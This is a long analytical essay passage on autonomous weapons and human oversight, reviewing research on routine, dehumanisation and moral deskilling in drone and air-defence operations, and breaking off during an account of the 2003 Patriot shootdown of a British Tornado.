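Barack Obama oversaw much of the programme as president. In a 2020 television interview that Renic and Schwarz quote, he said that the programme could create the illusion that it was not war, and that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". He said he had imposed reforms to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice". Obama had an interest in drawing attention to his reforms, but few people were better placed to know. His remark suggests that routine affected the officials who approved strikes as well as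 the crews who carried them out.

However, standards can fall without anyone becoming careless. Signature strikes were possible because officials had accepted behaviour as a basis for killing. A crew that attacked a group of men who matched an approved pattern may have applied the rule exactly. Kelman's concept of authorisation would then explain the strike better than routinisation. Showing an effect of routine would require comparing how carefully people applied the same rule to the tenth strike and the five-hundredth, and none of these accounts does that. Many drone crews also reported distress about the killing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition had simply numbed them.

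Güneysu counts the number of people watching as a safeguard. Several people usually saw a drone's video, some of them in other places and under less pressure. But extra observers help only if they look independently. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues found that having two people search together for rare targets did not improve detection. If each analyst assumes that another would have spoken up, six analysts may provide little more protection than one.

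### Routines that protect

An army without routines would be more dangerous than one with them. A checklist makes a tired crew confirm the coordinates. Legal review brings in someone who did not choose the target. To estimate civilian harm, planners have to find out whether anyone lives near the target. The officer who planned the My Lai operation did not say what his men should do with civilians. If a form had required him to write this down where others could read it, the operation might have gone differently.

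Renic and Schwarz accept part of this objection. They do not oppose every systematic way of fighting, and they value the fixed rules of humanitarian law because individual judgement has failed so often. They are concerned about a system that settles doubtful cases automatically by placing each person in a category. They think doubt gives people room to reason about whether an attack is right, and they cite the scholar John Emery's phrase "meaningful inefficiencies" for the delays that allow such reasoning.

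Experience with surgical checklists shows how much depends on the way people use them. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists and found no significant fall in deaths, although the hospitals reported that staff almost always completed them. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes stood for. The two groups of hospitals also differed in other ways, and many in Ontario may have had less room to improve.

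A routine prompts judgement when people have to find something out to complete it and what they find can stop the action. On a targeting form, an operator can answer "Is the civilian estimate below the limit?" in a second if both numbers are on the screen, but whoever set the limit has already made the judgement. To answer "Who else lives in this house, and how do you know?", the operator has to go back to the video. If the operator still doesn't know, the form should block the strike until someone does.

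Routine can also free time for judgement. If software reliably checks the coordinates, an operator who has one minute to review a strike can spend all of it assessing the people in the target area. This works only if commanders let the operator keep that minute instead of using the time saved to add more targets.

When an organisation divides the work among several people, someone also has to combine their findings. A lawyer who receives only the civilian estimate cannot notice that the phone changed hands last week. The five people in the earlier example would provide much better protection if one of them had to see all the evidence and explain why the strike should go ahead.

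Repetition can make even a good question ineffective. Operators asked "How do you know?" may watch ten minutes of video before answering the first time, but by the hundredth house they may type "pattern of life" without looking. The records would show a completed form either way, so some researchers favour inserting test cases with known errors to check whether anyone still stops them.

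## Dehumanisation of the people targeted

An operator who has to answer "Who else lives in this house?" may find that a family does and still approve the strike because the family doesn't seem to matter much. Kelman's third process, dehumanisation, would explain this indifference. He thought that killers stop seeing their victims as individuals with lives of their own and as members of a community. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage this because they process people as data.

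### Animals, objects and data

Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes two forms of dehumanisation. In the animalistic form, people deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as reason and self-restraint. Calling refugees vermin is an example. In the mechanistic form, they deny others the qualities that belong to human nature, such as emotion, and regard them as objects or machines. For example, a planner may think of villagers as obstacles on a supply route without hating them.

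The two forms often mix. Renic and Schwarz quote an account of the British campaign against Boer guerrillas in South Africa, in which the army organised its drives "like a sporting shoot" and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. The army thus treated the guerrillas as both animals and a quantity. In the American drone programme, some people compared targets to weeds and pests. An intelligence source told the journalist Jeremy Scahill that a hunted person was "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier, such as a phone number, that surveillance systems use to find someone. The source said that analysts eventually stopped using the target's name, and that the dehumanising began before anyone asked whether the killing was legitimate.

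*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, defines digital dehumanisation as "the process whereby humans are reduced to data", which then informs decisions that harm them. For example, a bank's software might refuse someone a loan partly because of where they live. An autonomous weapon might measure a person's weight, heat or movement and attack if the readings match its target profile, a general description of what to hit. Stop Killer Robots accepts that turning information about people into data is not always a problem.

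The campaigners' definition describes how a system treats people, whatever anyone thinks of them. Some philosophers use the word similarly, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "harms-based approach", where dehumanising someone means treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. Psychologists usually mean a state of mind. A weapon can reduce people to data without its overseer seeing them as less than human. A mine can kill whoever steps on it without anyone having an opinion of that person, and an analyst can work with phone numbers all day and still remember that they belong to people.

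### The dignity argument

Some critics hold that letting a machine kill a person is wrong in itself, whatever the overseer thinks. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, held that nobody should treat a human being like an object. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, he wrote that the targets of autonomous weapons have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to do it. The title of the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, expresses a similar idea.

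The main objection to the dignity argument is that war has always killed people who had no chance to appeal to anyone. An artillery crew can shell a trench without seeing the people in it, and a missile does the same damage whether a pilot or a computer chose the target. Renic and Schwarz reply that the offence to dignity lies in the process of targeting, because the machine cannot weigh a person's worth or recognise everything that might bear on whether that person is a legitimate target. This reply distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a drone with an attentive crew, but it works less well for artillery, since gunners may also know nothing about the individuals they kill. Defenders can answer that a human at least decided to shell the trench.

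If the dignity argument is correct, using the weapon is wrong however alert its overseers are, so the argument is not evidence that overseers lose their ability to oversee. That depends on whether people become less willing to spare someone they see as a data point.

### Bandura's shock experiment

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes the classic 1975 experiment on dehumanisation and harm, in which Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had volunteers supervise a group of problem-solvers. On ten occasions, the supervisors could punish poor performance with an electric shock and choose its strength. They did not know that the shocks never reached anyone. The researchers described the problem-solvers to some supervisors in humanising terms, to others in animal-like terms and to the rest neutrally.

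Supervisors gave stronger shocks to people described as animal-like than to people described in humanising terms. The punishments increased greatly when supervisors also shared responsibility for the decision. Supervisors would not use strong shocks on the humanised group, even when these seemed to improve performance. When shocks usually failed to help, supervisors punished the dehumanised group more and more severely. Bandura thinks they took each failure as further proof that these people deserved the punishment. A commander whose airstrikes have failed to end a rebellion might reason the same way.

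*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae et al., 2025) points out that describing people as a "rotten, animalistic bunch" in the experiment presumably made the supervisors dislike them too, and the dislike could explain the shocks. Targeting screens do not normally display insults, so if an operator becomes harsher because a man appears as a heat signature, the cause has to be something other than dislike.

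### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham studied dehumanisation without using insults. They defined it as a failure to recognise another person's mind, including the ability to plan, to feel pain, and to love or hate. In one of their five experiments, 363 Americans imagined having the chance to break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some were told they would receive $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The researchers either called him simply a "man" or introduced him as John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Participants rated their willingness to break his thumb from 1 to 7.

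| Reason for breaking his thumb | Willingness if he is a "man" | Willingness if he is John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

People were less willing to hurt John for money when they were told his name and character, but this made no real difference when they were punishing him. The difference between these two effects is suggestive, but it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.086), and people only imagined injuring his thumb.

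Of the dehumanisation experiments described here, this one comes closest to a targeting display. Participants lacked the details that would have made the "man" a particular person, much like an operator who sees someone labelled "adult male" on a screen. They were not told that he was stupid or bestial.

In another of the experiments, the researchers asked 101 participants about drone strikes. Some answered questions about strikes that cause "collateral damage to innocent Iraqi civilians", and the others about strikes that kill Islamic State terrorists. Participants who attributed less of a mind to Iraqi civilians approved more of the strikes that killed them (a correlation of −0.34 between perceived humanity and approval). The correlation was strongest for the civilians' perceived ability to feel things such as pain and fear (−0.44). Approval of killing terrorists was not significantly related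 to how human participants thought the terrorists were.

A correlation cannot show whether people approve of the strikes because they dehumanise the civilians, or dehumanise the civilians because they approve of the strikes. In a further experiment, people who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated that stranger as less human than people who only imagined the stranger did (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5). An operator might similarly come to see the neighbours as less human because the strikes keep killing them.

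By contrast, participants who imagined punishing a cruel man by pricking his finger while he slept rated him as more human than did those who imagined no harm to him (3.60 against 2.98). Rai and colleagues suggest that punishment makes sense only if its victim can understand it.

If this is right, reducing people to data is most dangerous for bystanders. An operator who thinks a militia commander deserves to die may want him dead whether the screen shows his name or a number. The commander's neighbours have done nothing to deserve to die, and the operator accepts their deaths as a side effect of killing him. The operator may accept those deaths more readily if the neighbours seem less like people, and they may appear only as a number in an estimate of civilian harm.

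### Over's challenge and the replies

In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over disputes the wider hypothesis that seeing victims as less than human leads people to harm them. Landry and colleagues summarise her case together with similar criticisms. Propagandists call their victims vermin, but they also call them criminals and traitors, terms that apply only to humans. Killers often humiliate their victims first, which would be pointless if they believed the victims could not understand humiliation. Florence Enock and Over later found that animal slurs lead people to think of a group as having undesirable human traits, such as corruption and arrogance. People may therefore use these slurs to express hatred for a group they fully recognise as human. If so, many studies of dehumanisation have measured dislike instead.

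Defenders answer that people can dehumanise a group without disliking it. Some European colonisers may have felt warmly towards indigenous peoples while believing that these peoples lacked a rational soul. Dehumanisation also comes in degrees. Committed Nazis knew that Jews belonged to the human species but denied that they had the moral qualities of full human beings.

Landry and colleagues tested the criticism by combining earlier studies that had 128,022 participants in total. After they accounted for dislike, people who openly denied a group's humanity were still more likely to support violence against it (a standardised effect of 0.30). Dislike barely predicted such support after they accounted for dehumanisation (0.04). But most of the earlier studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, which would miss the hatred that Over has in mind.

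The researchers surveyed 3,773 people living in real conflicts or under the threat of one, including Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, Hindus and Muslims in India, and Americans. This time they also measured anger, disgust, contempt and hatred. Dehumanisation predicted support for killing or war crimes in all seven samples, though much more weakly among Indian Hindus than among Ukrainians. The researchers also asked 1,180 people who had rated the other group well below fully human whether they meant it. About 59% said they literally believed it, while the rest had been speaking metaphorically, which gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

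They also ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched a video about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or regretted invading Ukraine. This reduced their support for war crimes against Russian soldiers by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. The material also made participants dislike the soldiers less, so the researchers needed a statistical model to separate the effect of dehumanisation from that of dislike. In the model, dehumanisation accounted for more of the change than any form of dislike did, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

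Part of the disagreement is about how to define dehumanisation. Landry and colleagues studied people who explicitly deny that a group is fully human, whereas Rai and colleagues studied people who overlook others' minds. When critics complained that this second definition was too narrow, Rai and colleagues defended its precision as "a feature of our research, not a bug" in *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018).

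The narrow definition is the one that fits an operator at a screen. Software that gives a villager a score of 87 is unlikely to convince anyone that the villager is less than fully human, but it might make the villager's fear and pain easier to overlook. The strongest evidence for dehumanisation concerns open contempt between enemies, so it does little to support the argument about data. The evidence on overlooking minds is more relevant, but it comes from small online experiments. All of this recent research measured people's attitudes rather than their behaviour.

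### Drone crews and distance

Many people assume that killing from far away is easy because the victims hardly seem real. Bandura holds that people find it easier to harm others when the suffering is out of sight and the effects of their actions are distant in space and time. He calls modern war "faceless". Milgram's experiments fit this view, since fewer people went to 450 volts when the learner sat in the same room as them.

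Distance no longer necessarily hides the people targeted. A bomber crew over a German city in 1944 was a few kilometres from the people below but saw fires and smoke rather than people. A drone crew may watch a man for days from another continent. They may learn when he eats and which children are his and, after a strike, see his family collect his body.

At My Lai, soldiers shot villagers despite standing only a few steps from them. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who rescued some of the villagers, first noticed a wounded girl from the air and marked her position with smoke so that someone would help her. Later he and his crew pulled a two-year-old boy from a ditch full of bodies. Bandura quotes him as explaining, "I had a son at home about the same age." Thompson saw the boy as a child who belonged to someone, which is how Kelman thought we see people when our restraint is intact.

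Drone crews show distress, though less than some accounts suggest. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They compared this with 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment and less than 1% in drone operators' medical records. Some operators may not tell their doctors about symptoms because a diagnosis could stop them from flying.

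Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared 709 American drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. About 8.2% of the drone pilots had received a mental-health diagnosis or counselling, compared with 6.0% of the others. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and earlier mental-health problems. The similar adjusted rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that a screen makes killing feel like a game.

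These figures are an imperfect measure of whether crews see their targets as people. In a systematic review of research on drone operators and intelligence analysts, Cherie Armour and Jana Ross (2017) pointed to ordinary strains of the job, such as long hours and shift work. A crew member who has nightmares about a strike probably saw the target as a person, but exhaustion may come only from a run of night shifts.

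Renic and Schwarz concede much of this in a note. They write that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, not among the combatants, and they acknowledge the many accounts of intimacy and strain. This weakens any simple link between distance and dehumanisation, and suggests that the danger may be greatest for people who work with names on lists and numbers in databases, because they can approve a killing without ever watching the person.

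However, a pilot who is haunted by one strike may still fire again the next day. Long observation can make a strike more likely if the crew watches a man bury bombs in a road and concludes that he deserves to die. If Rai and colleagues are right about punishment, seeing him as fully human would not then protect him. Long observation is more likely to protect his children, because a crew that has watched them leave for school every morning has a reason to wait until they are gone and knows when that will be.

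### When nobody watches

A drone pilot watches the target remotely, but an autonomous weapon can operate with no one watching. Suppose a handler enters a description of the targets and a boundary on the map, then sends the weapon to search a valley for armed men over the next six hours. When it finds a man with a rifle an hour later, the handler may be looking at something else or have no link to the weapon, so no one sees whether the man is guarding goats.

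This handler never encountered the man with the rifle, even as a number, so it would be odd to say that the handler has dehumanised him. The handler had no opportunity to see him as a person, and with a working video link might notice the goats and stop the attack. The psychological claim is more worrying. For it to be true, a handler who had worked with categories and scores for months would have to look at the same video and care less than before. None of the experiments on dehumanisation above followed anyone for months, so they cannot show such a change.

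How much human contact is lost also depends on the target. A gunner who fires at a distant tank rarely sees the people inside it, so replacing the gunner with a machine removes little contact. Much more is lost when an autonomous weapon targets individuals in a town, where a person watching might have noticed a limp, a raised hand or a child on someone's shoulders.

More information on the screen will not always make people more merciful. In the experiments with Israeli military personnel, detailed information overcame participants' extra reluctance to rely on software. Details such as the target's phone calls and his place in the militia can strengthen the case for a strike, though details about his family might weaken it. An armed force could therefore add much more detail to its displays while still showing the target's neighbours only as a number.

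Data can also make operators more aware of the people targeted. The bomber crew of 1944 had no estimate of how many people were in a building. A system that counts five residents gives the operator some reason to hesitate, even if it shows them only as a number. An operator who has just lost a friend might also judge a strike more calmly if the screen shows no faces to blame for the death.

A fair test would show operators the same proposed strikes on two displays. One might read "3 adults, 2 children, 91% confidence", while the other would also show the five people moving around the yard, but nothing else relevant to the decision. If operators approved more strikes on the children with the first display, the likely reason would be how the screen represented people. The test would have to include justified strikes as well as bad ones, because an operator who refused every strike after seeing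 a face would stop all the bad ones without being any better at telling them from justified ones.

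## Dehumanisation of the operator and the loss of moral skill

Kelman thought that a system of killing also dehumanises the people who kill within it. Someone who obeys without question in a job that has become routine stops acting on their own values and view of the consequences. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, Kelman writes that such a person "becomes alienated within his task".

Kelman's claim is about what killers do, and they may not feel any less human. Vaes and Bastian suggest that perpetrators may see themselves as less human to the extent that they acknowledge the harm they caused, so feeling less human may even require an active conscience. Kelman's functionary might feel quite normal, because the harm seems to be someone else's responsibility.

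Kelman describes the loss of agency as a result of obedience and routine, so it is hard to treat it as a further cause of killing. It may also be temporary, like the soldiers' loss of restraint at My Lai. The philosopher Shannon Vallor explains how a lasting loss of judgement could happen, a process she calls moral deskilling.

### Technification

Renic and Schwarz call the operator's loss of agency "technification", a word they take from the German philosopher Günther Anders. In 1959 Anders began writing to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who had played a minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Eatherly was then a psychiatric patient and felt immense guilt. Anders feared that technology now let people take part, "like screws in a machine", in actions they would reject if they could see or imagine the effects.

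Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons dehumanise everyone involved, from the commander to the target. They compare an operator on the loop to an executable file, software that runs when triggered. Such an operator still processes information, but their thinking has become separated from feeling. Renic and Schwarz expect this to happen gradually as the person works within the system.

Eatherly is an awkward example for this argument. He may have been a screw in a machine on the day of the bombing, but his conscience evidently survived, since people rarely feel guilt for acts they don't regard as their own. It seems to have troubled him too late rather than decayed. Some defenders of autonomous weapons think that sparing soldiers this guilt is a reason to use them.

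Technification covers both a lack of opportunity to judge, as when an operator has three seconds to stop an attack, and a loss of the capacity to judge. Renic and Schwarz's historical examples do not show how often people lose that capacity.

### Vallor's argument for moral deskilling

In Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, the argument has four steps:

1. Judging when and how to use force is a skill.
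2. People acquire this skill through repeated practice.
3. Automation takes over the decisions that give soldiers this practice.
4. Soldiers therefore lose the skill or never acquire it.

The first two steps come from Aristotle, who held that people become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first by following someone who is already honest. With practice they learn whom to tell, when and how. Vallor distinguishes this kind of skill from virtue. A person might see the right thing to do and still not do it, so virtue also requires reliable motivation. For oversight, moral skill is part of competence, and virtue adds the willingness to refuse.

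The word "deskilling" comes from the study of factory work. In 1974 Harry Braverman used it to describe how machine tools and new methods of management had reduced the value of craftsmen's skills. Vallor acknowledges that computers have often had the opposite effect by freeing people from filing and copying to do harder work. She says that whether a particular technology deskills its users is an empirical question, and she warns of a risk rather than reporting something she has observed. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) gives more attention to the possibility that technology could improve moral skills.

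For the third step, Vallor argues that keeping a human on the loop would not preserve the practice. A supervisor might have a fraction of a second to veto an attack while watching dozens or hundreds of machines, with less discretion than an air traffic controller. Even with more time, supervisors would need expertise in making such decisions to deserve the authority to overrule them. People gain that expertise by making the decisions themselves, learning from the results and being corrected by experts, so supervisors cannot gain it if machines make all the decisions.

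Vallor also thinks the loss would matter even if machines decided as well as people or better, because moral skill is valuable in itself. She compares it to craftsmanship, whose disappearance people regret even when factories make good furniture. One can reject this claim and still accept the argument about supervisors, because families living near a target still need someone who can recognise a bad strike.

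### Where soldiers learn moral judgement

In 2004 Paul Scharre was a soldier in an American sniper team on the Afghan border. A girl of about five or six came towards the team with some goats, scouting for Taliban fighters. Scharre believes she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her, even when they later discussed what they could have done differently. Hovd (2023) retells this story in *Tools of war and virtue* to show the kind of judgement that people fear losing.

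The story supports the idea that good judgement can be immediate, like a skill, without calculation. But the snipers are unlikely to have learned in combat not to shoot little girls. This is Hovd's main objection to Vallor, who wrote in a later paper that soldiers can acquire virtues such as courage only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. Hovd points to Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot at My Lai and one of Vallor's own examples of military virtue. Thompson grew up in a family that condemned racism in the American South, was a boy scout and took an active part in his church. These experiences may have prepared him for My Lai at least as well as flying did.

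Hovd adds that most soldiers spend too little time at war to form habits of character there. If the relevant judgement could be learned only in war, civilian politicians would also have no basis for judging what their armed forces do.

These objections work well for flagrant wrongs but less well for many of the decisions overseers face. A kind and sensible recruit may not realise that men standing in rows on an infrared video could be praying. A good upbringing also does not teach anyone how much danger to a neighbourhood is excessive when the target is a rocket launcher. Such judgements probably depend on experience with similar cases, so Vallor's second premise is more convincing for the specialised part of the job than for basic decency.

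Practice can also make judgement worse. The soldiers of Charlie Company had spent weeks in the field before My Lai, and many of them seem to have learned in that time to see villagers as enemies. Vallor's account allows for this, because in it moral skill requires good role models and correction as well as repetition. So fighting without machines doesn't necessarily build moral skill. An operator who never learns whether the men in rows were praying may grow more confident without getting better at judging.

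Hovd thinks the danger lies less in individual character than in institutions. A skill depends partly on its surroundings. When American college basketball banned dunking in 1967, good dunkers lost an advantage without losing any ability. Similarly, an officer might judge well in a headquarters that provides time, legal advice and colleagues who argue, and badly after software has removed all three. If Hovd is right, the officer would have lost the opportunity to use a skill, and should judge well again once those conditions are restored. That loss would be easier to reverse than the one Vallor describes.

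### Soldiers with different skills

The theologian Nigel Biggar rejects Vallor's conclusion. In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that drone pilots will develop less physical courage than soldiers at the front but more prudence, because they gain experience making decisions without pain, fear or anger to distort them. He says they will be "differently skilled, not de-skilled". Rebera and Wood (2025) similarly hold that martial virtues still matter in ethical decisions, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine.

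These examples are good evidence that distance alone does not destroy judgement. They do not settle the dispute with Vallor, because Biggar's pilots still decide whether to strike and so still practise moral judgement. A handler who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley may make one decision where a drone pilot would have made ten.

Biggar's view of autonomous weapons even gives some support to Vallor's argument. He says that such a weapon cannot exercise prudence, and that people could be justified in launching one only in grave circumstances and after facing the worst that might happen. Those people would need a great deal of prudence. If Biggar is right that prudence comes from experience in making decisions, an armed force that delegates most of its decisions to machines may have few people fit to decide whether to launch such a weapon.

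Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, raise a more basic doubt about whether deskilling, an idea from the study of industrial labour, is the right tool for studying soldiers' morality. They also think the debate confuses the warrior with the soldier and relies on a "highly speculative" understanding of autonomous weapons. They still regard the question as critically important.

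Güneysu replies to Biggar that people with new but lesser skills have still been deskilled. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the new skills are lesser. He tells Guha and Galliott that their charge of speculation would be fair if deskilling were not already well documented in other professions, and that it would be natural for it to happen in armed forces too. He cites, among other examples, research on nursing, where new technology split up the work and reduced the skill it required. Such research makes the worry reasonable, but a nurse who no longer calculates doses by hand has not necessarily become worse at deciding whether a patient should receive the drug.

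Güneysu is concerned about a slow change in military culture rather than a single violation of the law. He expects that soldiers who trust a machine's solutions will stop asking whether those solutions are moral. Their virtues would then remain, but with little substance, and the armed forces would train new recruits to a lower moral standard.

He thinks early signs may be visible in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers ridiculed dead and grieving people. In one case he cites, soldiers demolished a building and recorded it as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. But he also blames military superiority, distance and harsh rules of engagement, and says more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation AI causes. The birthday recording is particularly weak evidence for deskilling by automation, because soldiers can demolish a building and joke about it without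 a targeting system.

### Skill at solving the wrong problem

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes a different kind of damage, in which people continue to reason but about a narrower question. She argues that working inside fast digital systems pushes people towards the machine's priorities of speed and optimisation, which may result in "a de-skilling of moral faculties".

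In the essay *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz argues that Cold War deterrence theory turned ethics into "a technique for solving optimisation problems", and that military AI fits easily into the same way of thinking. The decision about how many civilians an attack may kill becomes a calculation of collateral damage. This turns the people at risk into data, and the person doing the calculation into a working part of the system.

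An officer planning a strike might have an estimate of six civilian deaths and a limit of five. By choosing a smaller bomb and a later hour, the officer might reduce the estimate to two. This valuable skill could save four lives, but the officer can use it without considering whether the target is worth killing at all. After several years, the officer could be excellent at lowering estimates and badly out of practice at considering that question. Biggar might call this officer differently skilled, though he probably did not have this kind of difference in mind.

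Schwarz's argument is philosophical, and neither work measures anyone's reasoning. Computers are not the only cause of the problem, as the American use of body counts in Vietnam showed. Vallor likewise concedes that legal templates and decision trees can replace moral reasoning.

Filler (2026) writes in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing risk is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their part in moral decisions. Commanders who need a pretext presumably still know that the decision is theirs but are unwilling to make it, and practice in moral reasoning might not cure that unwillingness.

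Schwarz also points out that frequent software updates can make it hard for operators to learn how to supervise a machine. Operators need a mental model of how the machine behaves, which takes time to build, and an update can make that model out of date. An operator might learn in March that the system mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, then in April get a new version that recognises tractors but mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. Practice on the old version would then not be enough to keep the operator competent.

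### Evidence from endoscopists and airline pilots

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once they had the AI, they used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

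| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. One explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the AI's prompts searched less carefully without them.

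But the study was observational, and other things changed as well. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas less often than before they had it, which suggests that loss of skill was not the only cause of the decline. The study also did not test whether the doctors recovered after a longer period without AI, which matters because a careless habit that disappears in a week is a much smaller problem than a lost ability.

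Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

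Manual skills can suffer too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand, and found that recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Neither study had tested the same pilots years earlier, so neither directly observed a decline.

The trouble Casner's pilots had with thinking tasks is the more relevant result for weapons overseers, whose job is mostly to follow a situation and notice when something is wrong. The endoscopy study is also relevant because finding an adenoma on a video resembles finding a child on one. Both studies make it plausible that overseers could become worse at noticing things.

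The studies of doctors and pilots provide much less evidence about moral judgement. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, and a simulator can record how far an aircraft strayed from its course, but no similar test can confirm that killing a militia commander was worth the lives of two of his neighbours. A doctor who misses more adenomas also still cares whether patients get cancer, so these studies do not show whether operators stop caring about the people they target.

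No published study appears to have measured weapons operators' moral judgement before and after they worked for a long period with autonomous systems. The cadets who spent three months with a robot adviser changed their answers to a dilemma, but that experiment measured the robot's influence, not a loss of skill. Psychologists can test moral reasoning with the Defining Issues Test, in which people read dilemmas and say which considerations matter most. Researchers could give it every year to handlers and, for comparison, to soldiers who still choose targets themselves. A good score would not prove that a handler could spot the praying men on the video, so researchers would also need to test handlers on recorded strikes.

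### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots had learned their work before the researchers tested them, but a recruit who has only ever used autonomous weapons has no earlier skill to lose. Some medical educators call this "never-skilling".

A school experiment gives some idea of how operators could lose moral skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics, some of them with an AI chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without help. They did not think they had learned less. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did much better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

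The students were learning mathematics over a few sessions, which is very different from learning when to stop an attack. But the experiment shows that people can perform well with a machine and still not learn what they would need without it. It also shows that whether they learn depends on how the machine helps, as Vallor's remark about an empirical question suggests. A weapon that shows a recruit only its chosen target resembles the chatbot that gives answers. A training system could instead have the recruit assess the scene before it explains what the recruit missed.

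Repeated tests could reveal that an experienced officer is losing a skill. A recruit who never acquired it might score at the same level for ten years, and only a comparison with people who had trained differently would show that the scores had always been low. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found with lists of syllables in the 1880s, so a refresher course might be enough for the officer, but the recruit would need the original training.

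Someone would also have to be able to give that training. Vallor thinks that beginners need to learn from people with good judgement, and that machines work too differently from people to serve as models. If a unit replaces a fifth of its handlers each year with recruits who have only used autonomous weapons, then after five years only about a third of its handlers will have experience of choosing targets themselves, and many of those will soon be due to leave.

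## People who already supervise automated weapons and machine-chosen targets

Without long-term tests of weapons operators, the closest evidence comes from people who already do similar work. For decades, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, and official inquiries have examined several of the crews' worst mistakes. More recently, intelligence officers have reviewed people and buildings that software proposed as targets, though most of what is known about these officers' work comes from journalists.

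### The Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot is an air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile and displays it as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise every launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an army psychologist, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the logic of the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where it is easier to mistake one object for another. In its first guidance, the army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode.

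That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the army came home complacent, and his warnings in 1992 had no effect. The Patriot may also have been much less successful than the army believed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites official claims that it destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but also a congressional report that put the figure below 9%. Bode and Watts add that the army became confident enough in automatic mode to cut its crews' training and experience.

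### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen aboard.

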